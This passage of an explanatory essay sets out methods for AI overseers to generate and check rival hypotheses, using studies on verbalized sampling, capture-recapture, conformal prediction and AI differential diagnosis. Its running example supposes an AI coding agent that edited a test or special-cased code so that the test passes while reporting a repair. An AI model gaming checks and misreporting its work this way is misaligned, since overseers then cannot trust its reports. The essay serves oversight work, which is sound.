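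The method is meant to undo an effect of preference training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues examined 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had scored as equally correct, and found that the raters tended to prefer the more typical text. They calculate that, among equally good answers, training on such ratings changes a model's original probability p to one proportional to p^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β. The term α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical text, and β is how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. The effect is like lowering the temperature. If γ is 2, an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. They argue that asking for a whole distribution brings back more of the original variety.

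In creative writing, verbalized sampling, which asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, gave 1.6 to 2.1 times the diversity of asking for one answer at a time. Much of that gain may come from asking for several answers at once. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, the average was 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. Verbalized sampling had a larger advantage over lists for poems, where it averaged 2.39 and lists averaged 2.07.

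Other comparisons are less favourable. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) asked models simple questions with many right answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8 per cent of the possibilities when asked for all of them and 87.2 per cent when it also had to give probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92.4 per cent without probabilities and 93.8 per cent with them. Asking for probabilities adds little work, but an overseer has no strong reason to expect it to produce more hypotheses.

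The probabilities could also mislead. When Claude 4 Sonnet gave probabilities for naming each US state, they closely matched how often the states' names appear in a large collection of web text. They reflected how common an answer is, but an overseer needs to know how likely a hypothesis is to be true. An overseer could test the probabilities by adding evidence against a hypothesis, such as an unchanged test file, and asking again. If the probability of "the agent edited the test" barely changes, the probabilities don't help the overseer decide what to check.

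Lowering the probability threshold that answers must fall below increases variety further. For hypotheses, this means asking for improbable ones, so it makes sense only after the overseer has collected the obvious explanations.

### Roles and perspectives

An overseer can also assign the assistant a different role in each conversation. In the coding case, it could answer as the test maintainer, as an engineer responsible for the machines that run the tests, and as a security reviewer. Each role works as a hint, much like a concept. Assigning sides in a debate is similar, but each debater has to defend its answer.

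Geng and colleagues tested personas drawn at random from a large general collection, with no special knowledge of the problem. These personas ranked just behind lists on chat requests. Roles chosen to match possible causes might do better, but the study did not include them.

When a model is asked to answer in several roles, each role needs a separate request that includes all the evidence. If the answers differ only in their jargon, the roles haven't produced distinct hypotheses. A role can also lead to an implausible hypothesis, because a model told to be a security reviewer may report a security problem whatever the evidence. Using different models instead of different roles has increased variety only slightly.

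### Telling the model what it has covered

Iteration becomes awkward after dozens of hypotheses, because the prompt has to include them all. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, which tests hypotheses about how two models differ, includes a way to replace the full list with a short summary. Once there are ten hypotheses, and again after about every ten that pass a provisional statistical test, the system updates its instruction:

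1. It turns every hypothesis so far into an embedding.
2. It sorts the embeddings into at most five clusters.
3. It picks the hypothesis nearest the centre of each cluster.
4. A language model summarises the themes of these representatives.
5. The system adds the summary to later prompts and tells the model to focus on different features.

A hypothesis passed validation if a separate model could use it to tell the two models' new responses apart better than chance, after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The table combines three collections of prompts and gives averages over three runs.

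| Change to the model | Hypotheses proposed | Hypotheses that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 200 | 146 |
| Editing ten facts | 200 | 91 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 200 | 11 |

Many hypotheses passed validation, so telling a model to look elsewhere doesn't have to fill a list with false ones. The low number in the last row probably means there were few differences to find. On two of the three prompt collections, so few hypotheses passed the provisional test that the system never summarised any themes. These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much variety the instruction added. Each hypothesis cost about $0.09 on average, mostly for proposing hypotheses and summarising themes, because validation used a much cheaper model.

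An overseer can do the same by hand, but should keep the themes narrow. For the six explanations of the passing test, a summary might be "a real repair, an edited test, special-cased code and an intermittent failure". The model could still suggest that the test never ran, whereas a broader theme such as "problems with the test" would steer it away from that explanation. The instruction has stopped helping when the new hypotheses are minor variations on the old themes, or when fewer of them pass checking after each update.

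### Searching with a varied pool

If a program can score hypotheses, a model can improve them over many rounds. In an evolutionary search, the model combines or alters the best candidates, the program scores the results, and the best go on to the next round. The candidates tend to become variations on one early success.

Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models*, reduce this problem by keeping two pools. Their method, EvoDiverse, selects strictly in a "cold" pool and more leniently in a "hot" one. If h is a candidate's error, its chance of selection is proportional to exp(−βh), and β is larger in the cold pool. From time to time, the method proposes swapping a cold candidate x₁ with a hot candidate x₂, and accepts with probability

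min{1, exp(−ξ(β₁ − β₂)(h(x₂) − h(x₁)))}

β₁ and β₂ are the β values of the cold and hot pools. The method adjusts ξ to keep the acceptance rate roughly steady, for example between 30 and 50 per cent. A hot candidate with a lower error always moves to the cold pool. If its error is higher by 0.2 and ξ(β₁ − β₂) is 3, it moves with probability exp(−0.6), or 55 per cent. Good ideas can therefore reach the cold pool without its candidates taking over the hot one.

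EvoDiverse ended a search for molecules that act on the protein JNK3 with about 90 diverse candidates, compared with about 50 for a standard search under the same limit of 10,000 evaluations. On a second protein, two separate pools with no swaps found slightly better molecules than EvoDiverse did. EvoDiverse also searched for scientific equations, with a limit of 1,000 evaluations, and found more accurate ones than two other searches in all four fields. Its equations were only 4 to 13 per cent more diverse than those from the better of the two, and the researchers measured diversity by embedding distance, which is a weak guide to whether equations make different predictions.

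Few overseers have a program that can score an explanation written in prose. For those who do, one warning sign is candidates that exploit the score, as a model did when researchers trained it to score well with a diversity judge. Another is two pools of candidates growing alike, which happened in a rival method that moved candidates between pools too freely. Splitting the evaluations between two pools also leaves fewer for each.

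### Comparing methods at an equal budget

Researchers often give each method the same number of answers, but some answers take more compute than others. For an overseer, the scarcest resource is usually the time of the person who reads and checks the hypotheses. A fair comparison therefore fixes the number of hypotheses that person sees, K, and records compute separately. If a method generates 30 hypotheses and filters them down to ten, K is ten, but the recorded compute includes generating all 30.

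*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) defines a suitable measure, distinct@K, as the expected number of different verified solutions among K answers. Repeats and wrong answers add nothing. The paper also measures the chance that two correct answers differ, which can be misleading if used alone. Suppose two methods each produce ten answers. The first produces two valid answers, each giving a different hypothesis. The second produces eight valid answers that cover six different hypotheses, two of which appear twice. The chance that two valid answers differ is 100 per cent for the first method and 1 − 4/56, or 93 per cent, for the second. But distinct@10, estimated from this one run, is 2 for the first and 6 for the second.

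To use distinct@K on real explanations, the evaluator needs a substitute for verification. Someone who does not know which method produced each hypothesis can mark it as plausible or not, then merge those that make the same predictions. Every method should have the same model and evidence, several runs per case, and some tuning on separate cases. Geng and colleagues think lists may have done better in their tests than in earlier ones because they tuned the list length and collected many more answers.

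### An order of attempts

No experiment described here tested these methods as a sequence. The order below starts with what takes the least effort and moves on to methods that need more requests or more preparation.

1. **Ask for one list.** Request up to ten explanations and a check that could rule out each one. Lists need only one request and did best among the simple methods in the newest comparison.
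2. **Show the list and ask for one more at a time.** GPT-5 found nearly all of the 27 block structures in HypoSpace when it could see its earlier proposals. Stop after two requests in a row that add nothing plausible.
3. **Start a new conversation with concepts.** Ask for the kinds of cause that could be involved, then for two hypotheses about each. This is the only prompting method here with a measured gain in hypotheses that make different predictions, though only over separate conversations. Roles are an alternative if the likely causes belong to different specialisms.
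4. **Summarise the themes and exclude them.** This is worth the effort when the overseer needs dozens of hypotheses and has a way to test them.
5. **Run a search with two pools.** This requires a reliable score and a budget for hundreds or thousands of evaluations.

This sequence excludes raising the temperature because the benefits are small and it lowers quality. Most overseers will not need all five steps. An overseer who has four plausible hypotheses after the first step and only a few minutes to check them should test those before asking for more, because the results may rule out several and suggest where to look next.

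## Checking that each hypothesis is plausible and that none is missing

Once an overseer has a list of distinct hypotheses, they still need to drop those that do not deserve a check and find out whether the list omits something important. The existing evidence helps a lot with the first task and much less with the second.

### Testing each entry against the evidence

For each hypothesis, the overseer asks how surprising each observation would be if that hypothesis were true. The observations should be free of interpretation, so the overseer should record "the test failed on Monday and passed on Tuesday" rather than "the agent repaired the failing test", which assumes an explanation. An observation that is equally likely under every hypothesis, such as the agent's confident report, favours none of them.

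Few observations rule out a hypothesis completely. Suppose the overseer has excluded an edited test and special-cased code, and now gives a real fix a probability of 77 per cent and an intermittent failure 23 per cent. The old code then fails the original test 100 times in a row. If an intermittent fault would let the test pass one time in 20, the chance of that result is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent, and the probability of an intermittent failure falls to about 0.2 per cent. But if the fault would let the test pass only one time in 100, the chance of that result is 37 per cent, and the probability of an intermittent failure falls only to about 10 per cent.

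### Wording the threshold

Whether a hypothesis is live, and so deserves a check, depends on four quantities. If p is its probability, L the loss that finding it would prevent, d the chance that the check would reveal it, and c the cost of the check, the check is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c

Comparing the test files takes one minute and is almost certain to reveal any edit, which would save forty hours of repairs. The comparison is therefore worthwhile if the probability of an edit is above 1/2,400, or about 0.04 per cent. A filter that dropped every hypothesis below 5 per cent would remove the hypothesis that the test was edited, which the overseer put at 2 per cent, but keep a 30 per cent hypothesis that made no difference to any decision.

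The threshold also depends on which check is available. Spending three hours reading every changed line would be worthwhile only if the probability of an edited test exceeded 180/2,400, or 7.5 per cent. An overseer can therefore run the quicker check and reasonably skip the three-hour one.

An instruction to list "plausible" explanations lets the assistant decide how likely an explanation must be. A better instruction would be "Include any explanation that fits the evidence and has at least a 1 in 20 chance of being true. Also include any with at least a 1 in 200 chance if missing it could waste a day's work or more." The lower limit excludes explanations as unlikely as a cosmic ray. The assistant should state the probability and the potential loss separately, since its probabilities may be poor and the overseer may know better how much could be lost. It should also list the explanations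 it rejected, with a reason for each, so that the overseer can catch a wrong exclusion.

### Whether agents act on contrary evidence

Whoever maintains a list of hypotheses should use new results to rule some out. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents do this, using more than 25,000 runs in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as simulating a material, while others required hypotheses. In one of these, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a limited sample of solution by adding reagents and observing colours and precipitates. The researchers paired three models with two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its prompts and runs its tools.

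To study the reasoning, they took a sample of the runs (626, according to the appendix) and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step as, for example, a hypothesis, a test or a piece of evidence, then link the steps that depended on one another. In 68 per cent of these runs, the agent gathered evidence and did not use it. In 26 per cent, it revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence, and in 71 per cent it never revised a belief. The table gives the rates by model, as percentages of runs.

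| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence collected but never used | 81 | 77 | 35 |
| Contrary evidence led to a revised hypothesis | 41 | 21 | 13 |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23 | 24 | 8 |

The 68 per cent is the share of runs with at least one unused result, not the share of evidence that the agents ignored. An agent that runs more tests also has more chances to leave a result unused. Claude made the most tool calls and had the highest rates of both unused evidence and revision. The 26 per cent is a share of all runs, including those in which the first hypothesis was right and needed no revision. Unresolved contradictions are closer to what an overseer should worry about, and they were less common.

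The labelling may also exaggerate the problem. Claude saw 20 messages at a time and was told to omit any link it was unsure of, so evidence that an agent used much later could be counted as unused. One passage in the appendix gives Claude's revision rate as 4 per cent, but the detailed table gives it as 41 per cent. The study is good evidence that agents often fail to use results, but its percentages are rough.

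Newer models have the same weakness. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) tested agents running models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5 on problems with an official answer, after withdrawing or reversing the data behind that answer. When the data were withdrawn, agents stated in only 35 per cent of runs that the remaining data were insufficient to answer the question, and in 84 per cent of those runs they still gave the official answer. When the data supported a different answer, agents gave that answer in 61 per cent of runs and kept the official one in 30 per cent. Some agents may have known the official answer from training. An overseer's assistant could likewise give a familiar explanation that the evidence does not support.

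*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined runs that had failed. In 68 of them, or 72 per cent, evidence against the agent's mistake was available before the failure became visible. Agents acted on that evidence in seven of these runs, never mentioned it in 41, and acknowledged it but carried on in 19. The sample excludes any runs that agents rescued by using such evidence, so it cannot show how often that happens. When a correction failed, the agent had typically made a new plan but kept the belief that caused the problem.

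An overseer should therefore keep the list in a separate document and, after each result, ask for a verdict on every entry (ruled out, less likely, unchanged or more likely) and the observation behind it. Two smaller studies support this. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own work spent 83 per cent of its steps on tests and none on updating beliefs, while an agent that had to keep a record for each hypothesis tied every change of belief to a piece of evidence. In the simulated medical case of *Ask WhAI* (2025), agents revised their beliefs most reliably when a moderator or prompt pointed out a contradiction. Early notes in the patient's record kept influencing the agents after contrary evidence arrived, and hiding those notes reduced the effect.

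It is also safer to ask for the verdicts in a new conversation that contains the evidence and the list of hypotheses but no earlier conclusions. When Ríos-García and colleagues started agents from a point near the end of a failed run, success on the ion and molecular-structure tasks fell to 12 per cent or less.

### Why people overlook omissions

In 1978, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested how well people allow for entries missing from a fault tree, a diagram that divides the causes of a failure into branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the details.

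The tree showed why a car might fail to start. Some participants saw the full version, which had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh category, "all other problems". Others saw a tree with three of the six branches missing. The instructions warned everyone that the main categories probably did not cover all possibilities. Participants then divided 100 starting failures among the categories they could see.

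If people had allowed for the missing branches, "all other problems" would have absorbed their share.

| Participants and missing branches | "Other" with the full tree (per cent) | Correct share after removal | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 |

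The students moved only 16 per cent of the missing share into "other" in the first case and 28 per cent in the second, and gave the rest to the branches they could see. The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved 41 per cent. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people, which is a little harsh given that difference, although the groups were small (16 mechanics saw the shortened tree). In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also judged starting failures of every kind to be less common.

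Later work supports and qualifies the finding. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still did not adjust fully. Researchers disagree about why the bias occurs. *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (Russo and Kolzow, 1994) tested three explanations: that unlisted causes do not come to mind, that people are unsure which causes belong under which branch, and that they trust the tree to be complete.

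*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) proposes a different mechanism, in which people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. Even leading experts in decision analysis did this. Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, mostly replicated a closely related effect with 603 participants, though it was weaker than in the original. Starting from equal shares cannot fully explain the car experiment. With four categories, someone who started at an equal share and moved towards the correct 46.8 per cent for "other" would have given it between 25 and 46.8 per cent. All three groups gave it less than 25 per cent, which suggests that they also failed to think of the missing causes.

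In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), Messeri and Crockett describe a broader form of the problem, which they call the illusion of exploratory breadth. Scientists under this illusion believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI tools are good at testing. Messeri and Crockett compare this to the spread of online studies in social science, which made questionnaires more common and observations of behaviour rarer. An overseer whose assistant can read code but cannot inspect the test machine may likewise come to think every failure is a fault in the code.

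Their article is an argument about a future risk and includes no experiment. Bisht and colleagues cite an analysis of 41.3 million papers in which AI adoption was associated with a 4.63 per cent reduction in the range of topics studied. That fits the prediction of a narrower search, but it does not show an illusion, which would require that scientists failed to notice the narrowing.

### Estimating how many hypotheses are missing

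Intuition is a poor guide to how many hypotheses are missing, so an overseer can estimate the number from how much two lists of hypotheses overlap. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch, mark and release some animals, then count how many in a second catch are already marked.

Suppose an assistant gives eight distinct hypotheses in one conversation and six in another, and four appear in both. The first list contains four of the second list's six, so it seems to catch two-thirds of what there is to find. If its eight hypotheses are two-thirds of the total, the total is 12. In general, with lists of n₁ and n₂ hypotheses and m shared,

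estimated total = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m = 8 × 6 ÷ 4 = 12

The two lists contain 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 different hypotheses between them, so about two remain unseen.

With numbers this small, a single decision about whether two entries are the same can change the estimate a lot. If the overseer matches only three pairs, the estimated total is 16, of which five are unseen. With five matches, the total is 9.6, of which less than one is unseen. Before comparing the lists, the overseer should define "different" and remove implausible entries. Far-fetched hypotheses rarely appear on both lists, so they inflate the estimate by lengthening the lists without adding matches. The two lists must also come from separate conversations.

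The method assumes that a hypothesis on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This assumption fails when both lists come from sources with the same blind spots. Suppose there are 20 live hypotheses, but the assistant can think of only 12. If one conversation finds eight of those 12 and the other finds six, the lists will share four on average. The estimate is again 12, which implies that the lists missed two hypotheses when they actually missed ten.

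The estimate is also too low if the assistant could produce every hypothesis but is much more likely to list some than others, because the likely ones tend to appear on both lists and each match lowers the estimate. Suppose six of the 20 hypotheses are obvious and have a 90 per cent chance of appearing on each list, while the other 14 have a 10 per cent chance. Each list will have 6.8 hypotheses on average, with five shared, which gives an estimate of about nine.

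Using a second model instead of a second conversation only partly solves this, since different models' errors are correlated. One likely cause, according to Bisht and colleagues, is that scientific papers seldom record failed attempts or a laboratory's practical knowledge, so models trained on them share those gaps. A list from someone who runs the test machines would be a better second source. Even then, the estimate is best treated as a minimum, because a low figure may only mean that these sources have no more hypotheses to offer. A high figure is still a good reason to keep searching.

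### Conformal prediction sets

Capture-recapture estimates how many hypotheses are missing. Conformal prediction instead controls how often the true one is. It uses past cases with known answers to decide how many candidates to include in a new one:

1. The overseer collects past cases, for example 99 software incidents whose cause is now known.
2. For each case, the assistant gives every candidate cause a probability. The case's score is 1 minus the probability of the true cause, so a high score means that the assistant did badly.
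3. The overseer chooses an acceptable rate of misses, α, such as 10 per cent, and finds the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α) when the scores are in increasing order. Here that is 100 × 0.9, the 90th.
4. In a new case, the set includes every candidate whose score is no higher than that. If the 90th score is 0.96, the set includes all causes with a probability of at least 4 per cent.

The set will then contain the true cause at least 90 per cent of the time. The new case's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places among the old scores, so it has a 90 per cent chance of falling within the first 90. The guarantee holds however bad the assistant's probabilities are, although worse probabilities lead to larger sets.

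It depends on the new case being exchangeable with the old ones, which roughly means it comes from the same mix of cases. That assumption can fail if the agent is a new version, the codebase is unfamiliar, or the agent behaves differently once it has more access.

The guarantee is also an average over all incidents. If nine incidents in ten are ordinary bugs and one is tampering, a method that covers the true cause in 98 per cent of the bugs and 18 per cent of the tampering reaches 90 per cent overall. The method also ignores how much harm missing a hypothesis would do. With a cut-off of 4 per cent, the set would omit the edited test, which the overseer put at 2 per cent. An overseer should add any plausible hypothesis that the set excludes. Trials have examined how such sets affect people's decisions, but the guarantee covers only whether the set contains the true cause.

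A further difficulty is that nobody can list all of a language model's possible answers in advance. If the true cause was missing from the assistant's list in ten or more of the 99 past incidents, each of those cases has a score of 1, and so does the 90th case. The set would then have to include every possible cause.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (2025) addresses this by sampling answers from a model and letting the set include an extra entry that stands for all other answers. The guarantee is then that the true answer will, with the chosen probability, be either among the sampled answers or covered by the extra entry. The paper also gives a way to divide a limited number of samples among the questions.

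A set containing only "everything else" would always satisfy the guarantee but give the overseer no information. Anyone judging such a system should therefore check how often its sets need that entry.

### An entry for "none of these"

An ordinary list also benefits from a "none of these" entry. Without one, ruling out the other hypotheses can make the last one look certain. Suppose the overseer assigns 60 per cent to a real fix, 20 to special-cased code, 18 to an intermittent failure and 2 to an edited test. If checks eliminate the last three, the fix rises to 100 per cent. If the overseer had instead reserved 15 per cent for "none of these" and scaled down the rest, the fix would have started at 51 per cent. After the same checks, its probability could be as low as 51 ÷ (51 + 15), or 77 per cent, if an unlisted cause would have produced the same results.

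Including the entry is not enough. The car experiment had an "all other problems" entry and an explicit warning, but people still gave the entry too little probability. An overseer should base the entry's probability on past cases where possible. If the true cause was missing from the assistant's list in six of 40 earlier incidents, 15 per cent is a sensible starting point.

Where there are no records, naming a few possible members of the category, such as a test that never ran, may help the overseer take the category seriously. Naming a few is better than naming many. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, people who had to think of more causes of failure gave "all other problems" a smaller share, apparently because the effort of thinking of them made such causes seem rare.

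"None of these" makes no definite prediction, but it becomes more probable when a result is improbable under every named hypothesis. Suppose the overseer starts by giving "none of these" a probability of 15 per cent. A result then comes in that had a 2 per cent chance under each named hypothesis and, the overseer guesses, a 20 per cent chance under some unlisted cause. The probability of "none of these" rises to (0.15 × 0.20) ÷ (0.15 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.02), or 64 per cent. If the overseer had guessed 10 per cent, it would still rise to 47 per cent.

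At that point, another check to separate the named hypotheses is unlikely to help. The overseer should gather broader evidence, such as the complete log of the test run, and ask for a new list based on it. If a decision cannot wait, the overseer should prefer one that is easy to reverse, such as delaying the release or limiting it to a few users. A judge in a debate may need the same entry, because both debaters can be defending wrong answers.

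## What AI differential diagnoses contain and add

Doctors routinely write differential diagnoses, and later tests often reveal the true condition. This makes medicine the best-tested case of an assistant listing hypotheses for a person who has to decide. But researchers usually know only which diagnosis was right, not which others the evidence allowed at the time.

The usual score for a differential diagnosis is top-n accuracy, the share of cases in which the first n entries include the right diagnosis. The difference between top-1 and top-10 accuracy is the share of cases in which the right diagnosis appeared second to tenth, a rough measure of what the rest of the list added.

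Neither score measures whether the other entries differ from one another. If a patient has a blood clot in the lung, a list with that diagnosis and nine unrelated conditions has the same top-10 accuracy as one with that diagnosis and nine names for pneumonia. The score also doesn't measure whether the wrong entries were worth considering, although a doctor who does not yet know the answer has to decide which entries to check.

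### The AMIE trial

The main controlled study is *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, by McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025). It tested AMIE, a language model that Google fine-tuned for medical reasoning, on 302 difficult case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (*NEJM*).

Twenty American specialists in internal medicine took part, and two of them read each case. Each wrote a list of three to ten diagnoses without help and then revised it. For the revision, one of the two, chosen at random, could use internet search and other references, and the other could also use AMIE.

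| List | Top-1 accuracy (per cent) | Top-10 accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| AMIE alone | 29.2 | 59.1 |
| Clinicians without help | 15.9 | 33.6 |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3 | 44.4 |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2 | 51.7 |

AMIE's advantage over search was in helping clinicians include the right diagnosis on their lists. It had little advantage in helping them rank that diagnosis first, which matters less to an overseer worried about omissions.

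The final scores probably understate that advantage, because the AMIE group started from a lower base. Using AMIE, that group added the right diagnosis to 73 lists and dropped it from 11, a net gain of 62 cases, or 20.5 percentage points. Using search, the other group added it to 37 and dropped it from 12, a net gain of 8.3 points. Subtracting these gains from the final scores gives an unaided accuracy of about 31 per cent in the AMIE group and 36 per cent in the search group.

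Some loss of correct diagnoses seems hard to avoid when physicians receive AI advice. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), the advice led individual physicians to correct 35 to 47 per cent of their wrong diagnoses, but they also abandoned some correct ones.

Clinicians using AMIE still did worse than AMIE alone, even though they could see images and tables that it could not. McDuff and colleagues suggest that the clinicians anchored on their first lists, and that asking them to write those lists before they saw AMIE's answers may have made this worse. AMIE's longer lists do not explain its lead, because cutting each one to the length of the clinician's list made almost no difference to its accuracy, so the entries removed seldom contained the answer.

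The study also measured how comprehensive the lists were. A specialist read the full report, including the expert discussion, wrote a list of five to ten diagnoses, and judged the other lists against it. The top rating meant a list contained every reasonable candidate. AMIE's lists received this rating in 55 per cent of cases, and clinicians' lists received it more often when they used AMIE than when they had no help. The paper also reports that clinicians did better with AMIE than with search, but it gives the same test statistic for both comparisons, which may be a copying error.

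This rating comes closer to measuring coverage than top-10 accuracy does, but it depends on one specialist per case, who already knew the answer, and it does not penalise repeated entries. The clinicians' lists averaged 7.6 entries with AMIE, 6.9 with search and 6.4 without help, so some of the improvement may have come from longer lists.

One of AMIE's published lists shows why distinct hypotheses are hard to count. The prompt asked for ten diagnoses covering many unique possibilities. Four of the ten were T-cell lymphomas: Sézary syndrome, mycosis fungoides, adult T-cell leukaemia/lymphoma, and "cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, not otherwise specified". The first two are types of cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, so the list mixes levels of detail, as a list with both "pneumonia" and "viral pneumonia" would. If the four lymphomas count as one hypothesis, the list has seven. But a test for the virus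 that causes adult T-cell leukaemia can separate it from the others, so a doctor might have good reason to list it separately. Top-10 accuracy would be the same however the lymphomas were counted.

### Newer models and longer lists

AMIE's scores are a poor guide to current models. AMIE was a version of Google's PaLM 2, and the preprint *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* appeared in December 2023. In April 2026, Brodeur and colleagues published a study in *Science* that compared a newer model with attending physicians on 76 emergency cases. According to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates, the model got the diagnosis right or nearly right at the first assessment in 67.1 per cent of cases, compared with between 50.0 and 55.3 per cent for the physicians.

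A longer list does not necessarily include the right diagnosis more often. Chan, Xu and Lv (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, ran DeepSeek-R1 on 100 *NEJM* cases and compared the results with published figures for GPT-4 on 70 others. R1 listed an average of 11.9 diagnoses per case and GPT-4 listed 9.0, but R1's lists included the final diagnosis in 48 per cent of cases and GPT-4's in 64 per cent.

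Chan and colleagues suggest that R1's longer lists may explain its lower figure, but adding a diagnosis to a list cannot remove the correct one. More likely, R1 proposed worse candidates or had harder cases. Chan and colleagues also call R1's lists more diverse, although they measured only length.

The diagnosis given as most likely was correct in 35 per cent of R1's cases and 39 per cent of GPT-4's. If those diagnoses were also on the lists, the other entries raised the share of cases with a correct diagnosis by 13 percentage points for R1 and about 26 for GPT-4. R1's other entries therefore seem to have been mostly padding, though this is uncertain because the two models were tested on different cases.

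*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, found that differential diagnosis was the weakest stage of medical reasoning for the 21 models tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus. The models worked through 29 teaching cases and had to select every correct option from a set at each stage. In many instances, they failed the differential diagnosis questions more than 80 per cent of the time.

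That figure sounds worse than it is, because a model failed a question if it missed one correct option or included one wrong one. A model that judged each of ten options correctly 85 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would still fail about 80 per cent of such questions (1 − 0.85¹⁰). The failure rate also combines omissions with wrong inclusions, which call for opposite remedies. The researchers left optional reasoning settings off, so the models may do better in ordinary use.

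A diagnosis's inclusion on a list also doesn't show how well the case supports it. Hirosawa, Harada and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this support in *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*. They gave a small language model the case description and calculated how predictable each listed diagnosis was to the model. In about nine lists out of ten, the right diagnosis was more predictable than the average wrong entry. However, the method could not reliably rank it above the highest-scoring wrong entry. The scores might help an overseer find entries that only pad the list, but a common disease may score well simply because its name appears often in text. Since the method scores each entry separately, it cannot detect when two entries are the same diagnosis.

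### Ratings from Kenyan clinics

Most of the studies so far used published cases, often chosen because they were difficult or instructive. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary consultations at 16 primary care clinics in Kenya. The clinicians, mostly clinical officers rather than physicians, could send their notes to GPT-4o by clicking a button and receive advice. Kenyan physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations from 2024.

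The reviewers judged that 94 per cent of the responses added new diagnostic insight and that 83 per cent showed strong reasoning about alternative diagnoses. Both definitions are generous. The 94 per cent includes answers of "somewhat" as well as "yes". The 83 per cent includes responses that rightly endorsed the clinician's own list, so a response could qualify without adding any alternative.

A diagnosis counted as "new" if it was absent from the notes, but a busy clinician may not write down every diagnosis they consider. The reviewers rated 23 per cent of the notes as inadequate or in need of significant improvement, so there was plenty for the model to add.

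A new insight is also not always a rival hypothesis. In one case, a clinician had diagnosed a 25-year-old woman with acute rhinitis, an inflammation of the nose. GPT-4o identified possible anaemia from her blood results, and the clinician added it to the record. This was useful, but anaemia did not compete with rhinitis as an explanation of her symptoms.

The reviewers had no confirmed final diagnosis to compare with the responses, and only one person reviewed most of the records. Their ratings are good evidence that GPT-4o usually added something that the notes lacked and a local physician found sensible. The ratings do not show how often the additions were correct or how many distinct alternatives each response contained.

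The additions usually did not change what clinicians recorded, either. Clinicians made no changes in response to the advice in 62 per cent of consultations, and revised the differential diagnosis in 184, or 12.5 per cent. Some may have rightly rejected the suggestions, but the reviewers found 362 consultations in which the clinician continued with a potentially harmful plan despite helpful advice.

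The model also left out a critical diagnosis in 37 of the 115 responses that reviewers considered potentially harmful. The final records reflected the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 cases (58 per cent). By contrast, the model's advice reduced the risk in only 22 per cent of the cases where the clinician's first notes had raised a safety concern. This comparison may exaggerate how readily clinicians accept bad advice, because some harmful responses endorsed a mistake already in the notes, so a clinician could "follow" them by changing nothing.

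### MAI-DxO and its challenger

Most of these systems produced a list from a single set of findings. Microsoft's MAI-DxO instead revises its list as evidence arrives. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 *NEJM* cases. The system starts with a summary of two or three sentences and has to request every further finding from a second model that holds the case file. One language model plays five roles:

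1. "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities after each finding.
2. "Dr. Test-Chooser" selects up to three tests that would best separate the leading diagnoses.
3. "Dr. Challenger" looks for anchoring, points out contrary evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the favourite.
4. "Dr. Stewardship" objects to expensive tests that would reveal little.
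5. "Dr. Checklist" checks that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

The panel then agrees to ask a question, order tests or give a final diagnosis. The second and third roles resemble Platt's strong inference because they favour tests that could exclude a hypothesis. Another model marks the final diagnosis as right if it would lead to much the same treatment as the true one, so it in effect compares hypotheses by the actions they call for.

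OpenAI's o3 model reached 78.6 per cent accuracy with a simple prompt and 81.9 per cent with MAI-DxO. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimated cost of tests fell from $7,850 to $4,735 per case. Across models from several companies, MAI-DxO raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, with larger gains for weaker models.

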